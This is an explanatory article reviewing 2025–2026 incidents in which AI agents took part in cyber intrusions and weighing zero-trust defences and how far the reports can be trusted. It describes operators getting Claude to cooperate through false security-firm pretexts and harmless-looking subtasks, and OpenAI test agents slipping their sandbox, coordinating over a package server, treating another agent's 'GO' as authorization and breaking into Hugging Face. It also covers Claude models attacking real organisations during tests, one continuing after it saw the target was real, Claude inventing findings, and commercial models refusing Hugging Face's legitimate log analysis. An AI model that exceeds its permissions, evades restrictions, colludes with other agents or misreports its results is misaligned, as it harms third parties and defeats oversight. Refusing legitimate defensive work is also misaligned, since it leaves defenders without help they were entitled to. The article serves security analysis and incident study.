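Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

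People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen credentials or taking data out. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in between. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Nobody checked whether the supposed clients had agreed to a test. Inside the victims' networks, systems accepted credentials the agents had collected from other systems. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over ten days, and notified victims and the authorities.

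Some security researchers objected that the report gave defenders nothing to look for in their own logs. It lists no addresses or file hashes, names no victims and presents no evidence for the attribution to China. Larsen and colleagues, by contrast, published 20 network addresses that the Drift thieves had used.

The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of tactical work. It cites several operations per second as proof that the model ran autonomously, but ordinary scanning tools work that fast too, and the attackers relied heavily on them. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including credentials that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which may have taken more effort than the brief approvals suggest. The report is good evidence that intruders misused Claude on a substantial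 scale, but weaker evidence that they had to do little themselves.

### A ransomware attack in under ten hours

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a criminal case in which one human attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions, while agents carried out the steps. The attack took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 thinks human teams would have needed roughly two weeks. That makes the attack about 34 times faster than teams working day and night, but only eight times faster than teams working eight-hour weekdays.

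The agents found passwords and tokens in the company's own code and used them to get more powerful credentials, without needing a previously unknown flaw. But protections against unapproved changes stopped them from planting backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems. The attacker also had an agent leave the company an 80-page audit of its security.

The attacker claimed during ransom negotiations to have used AI. Unit 42 found supporting evidence, including scripts that appeared to be AI-generated and files that agents had used to pass information to one another. But the victim is anonymous, and Unit 42 sells a defence against attacks of this kind.

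### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the startup Cathedral used agents to enter Anthropic's business systems. It was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to government and companies.

According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account based on Washington Post reporting, Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for sales and administration. They reached meeting records, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. It is unclear how much Cathedral's staff guided them.

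Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the exposed data included some business contacts and basic user account records, but no source code, model weights or conversations with Claude. It added that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours do not cover the whole effort. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

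In its draft report, quoted in Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026), Cathedral called the episode a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the bounty's rules and failed to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum.

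Alex Stamos, a security executive at another AI company who read the draft at the newspaper's invitation, thought the findings were serious. 凤凰网 reports that he considers outside applications a hard problem for everyone but thinks Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic's own software had withstood days of direct attempts to break in, but as in the Drift theft, the company's security depended on the software it had connected to its systems.

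### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of 2026 involved no human attacker. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards because the test measured how well they could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

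The agents got around both restrictions through an internal server that supplied software packages, and they also used this server as a message board. Agents that were stuck on their tasks searched online for the answers. One found and shared 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials, which others combined with previously unknown flaws to take over Hugging Face servers. An outside investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

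One agent paused because it had no permission to attack an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as approval and continued, writing in its reasoning that "GO authorization" had arrived. No person had approved any of this, and the agent that posted the message had no such approval to pass on. Some other agents refused to take part.

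The intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores. Most already had the right answer but expected the grading program to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version of the program didn't do.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI software that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, reports that staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. An alarm at OpenAI led to the discovery of its agents' role only on 19 and 20 July. An OpenAI team had seen the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the people who handled a related incident in early July did not know what it meant.

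OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models for help with its investigation, their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so it used an open model on its own computers. In the espionage campaign, Claude had helped attackers who claimed to be defenders. Both failures happened because it is hard to establish who is asking and whether they have permission.

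### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude entered the systems of three real organisations. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected.

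The three models involved behaved differently.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched that of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. It continued even after its written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company whose scanner apparently treated packages from that library as safe, and the model obtained credentials from it. The library's own security system removed the package.
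- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The victims had assumed that a password, or a package's presence in a public library, was enough reason to trust what they received.

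Anthropic attributes these cases mainly to its testing arrangements, because the models were doing what it had asked while working from a false description of their surroundings. This fairly distinguishes them from the OpenAI case, where agents deliberately got around their restrictions. But Anthropic had no authority to let Claude attack those organisations, so Claude exceeded any permission Anthropic could have given. In another case in July, OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

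### What is new

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the novelty in the Hugging Face case was the operator's speed and autonomy, "not the moves it makes". The other cases mostly support this. The agents used stolen tokens, weak passwords and credentials left exposed, much as human intruders do. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) also finds that attackers mostly succeed through preventable gaps, including excessive permissions and poorly managed connections to other companies. OpenAI's agents did find new flaws, as skilled people also do.

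Hugging Face argues that countering attacks at machine speed requires equally fast defences. SecurityBrief Asia reports that a Palo Alto Networks study of more than 750 incidents found that the fastest attackers now steal data four times faster than a year earlier, and linked this to automation and AI.

Speed probably mattered most in the ransomware case, since a ten-hour attack can start after staff go home and finish before they return. It explains less about the other cases. The Drift thieves worked for ten days at human speed, OpenAI had six weeks of warning, and two of the organisations that Claude entered never noticed. A faster response wouldn't have helped in those cases unless somebody had first recognised the problem.

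The number of attempts may matter more than speed. A company could once hope that nobody would find a password exposed on an obscure page, because searching was tedious. Hundreds of agents can keep searching, and a single model tried 9,000 targets in one run. Obsidian Security, which sells security software, adds that defences depend on people hesitating. A tester who encounters unexpected customer data will usually stop and ask, but only one of Anthropic's three models stopped when the evidence showed that its target was real.

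Intrusions can also happen without an attacker, which is a larger change. OpenAI's agents looked for and exploited bugs because they were trying to pass a test. OpenAI had not wanted them to do this. No criminal or dishonest vendor was involved, and no one had stolen the agents' credentials or planted instructions for them.

This doesn't show that an assistant booking a flight would break into the airline's systems. The test required hacking, and OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". But METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's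 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What zero trust would have changed

Many company networks check people and programs carefully when they enter, then let them move around freely. A "zero trust" design gives no extra access to requests from inside the network. The system verifies which person or program sent each request and grants only the access needed for that job, for a short time.

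| Case | What zero trust could have prevented | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Large exports of data from unfamiliar addresses | Requests that looked like Drift's normal work |
| Espionage campaign | Use of one system's credentials to enter others | Claude's cooperation with operators who had valid accounts |
| Ransomware | Use of old tokens found in company code | The first entry through a public interface |
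| Cathedral | Access by business software to data it didn't need | Theft of data that the software did need |
| Hugging Face | The spread from one machine to several clusters | The takeover of the first machine |
| Anthropic's tests | Test machines' connections to the internet | Break-ins at organisations that accepted a weak password as proof |

The Drift theft is the strongest case for zero trust. Larsen and colleagues published 20 addresses, 18 of which belonged to Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. A sales chat tool has little reason to use Tor, so Salesforce could have refused those requests even though the tokens were valid. The thieves might then have switched to less conspicuous addresses, but limits on how much data Drift could export would still have reduced the damage.

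At Hugging Face, a machine that processed files uploaded by strangers could reach credentials for much more important systems. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) notes that the company published its own mistakes in assigning permissions. Narrower permissions would probably have contained the agents sooner. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends the same measures against agents as against human intruders: minimal permissions, short-lived credentials, and monitoring of accounts used by programs.

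Zero trust still depends on whoever issues the credentials. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents obtained the package server's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. A system that checked every request against that key would have accepted the forgeries. Zero trust also would not stop a hijacked agent whose requests stay within its permissions.

### How far the incident reports can be trusted

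Most of these accounts come from companies with a product to sell or a reputation to defend. In July, the SANS Internet Storm Center warned that a story about a dangerously capable model can also serve as marketing, and advised treating OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it.

Hugging Face described the break-in before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, and its account is consistent with OpenAI's. Two METR researchers and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period OpenAI asked them to examine as 7 to 13 July. Neither period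 includes late May, so OpenAI remains the main source on how its staff handled the first warnings.

The Drift theft is also well supported, because several companies confirmed it and others could search their logs for the published addresses. Cathedral and Anthropic agree on how the agents got in, and that shared account is more persuasive than either company's interpretation of the incident. The espionage and ransomware cases each rest on one company's investigation. They are evidence that such attacks happen, but precise figures for autonomy or speed are less reliable.

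We can't tell from these reports how common AI-run intrusions are, since the public learns of a case only if someone detects it and decides to publish it. Even a company that searches its own records may miss some. Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, only in August, after it had scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.
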